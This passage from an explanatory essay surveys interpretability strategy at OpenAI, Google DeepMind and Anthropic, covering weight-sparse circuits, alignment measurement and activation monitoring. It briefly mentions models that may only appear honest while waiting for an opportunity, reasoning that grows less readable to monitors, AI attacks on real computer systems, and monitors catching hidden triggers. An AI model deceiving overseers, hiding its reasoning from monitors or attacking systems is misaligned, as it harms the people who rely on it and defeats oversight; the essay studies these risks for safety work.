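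Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding soon after Google DeepMind's announcement. He compared it to stepping through a program with a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing what happened in between. The guesses may fit the printed values and still be wrong. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be either honest or waiting for an opportunity. Gao also argued that safety methods are more likely to work on future models if researchers understand why they work on current ones.

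Gao also thinks such research can measure its progress. In a weight-sparse model, researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit, check whether the circuit still does the task, and count its parts. Smaller circuits that pass the test indicate progress. This addresses the worry that researchers would only fool themselves, but not the worry about scale. For that, he has to bet that readable models will become efficient enough, or that sparse models can explain ordinary ones accurately.

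Much of the disagreement is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Nanda and colleagues expect that if it arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will resemble current language models, so methods that help with today's models should still be useful. Somebody who expects more time, or very different systems, has more reason to invest in basic understanding. Neither side claims that current tools are enough on their own to approve a model. OpenAI's measurements don't depend on full understanding either. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and describes three kinds of imperfect evidence: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

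Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at a higher level. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had made this change over the past year, having historically focused on fully understanding how networks work.

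Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need ways to watch activations directly. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, have also created a need for investigators who can explain why a model acted as it did. Lindsey's case, unlike Nanda's, doesn't include the claim that full understanding is out of reach.

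A monitor running during use could react to activations that didn't occur during any inspection before release. The toy classifier's sticker detector, for example, stays at zero until a sticker appears, and the monitor would be running when that happens. But it would have to recognise an activation that nobody has seen before, and do so before the model's action takes effect.
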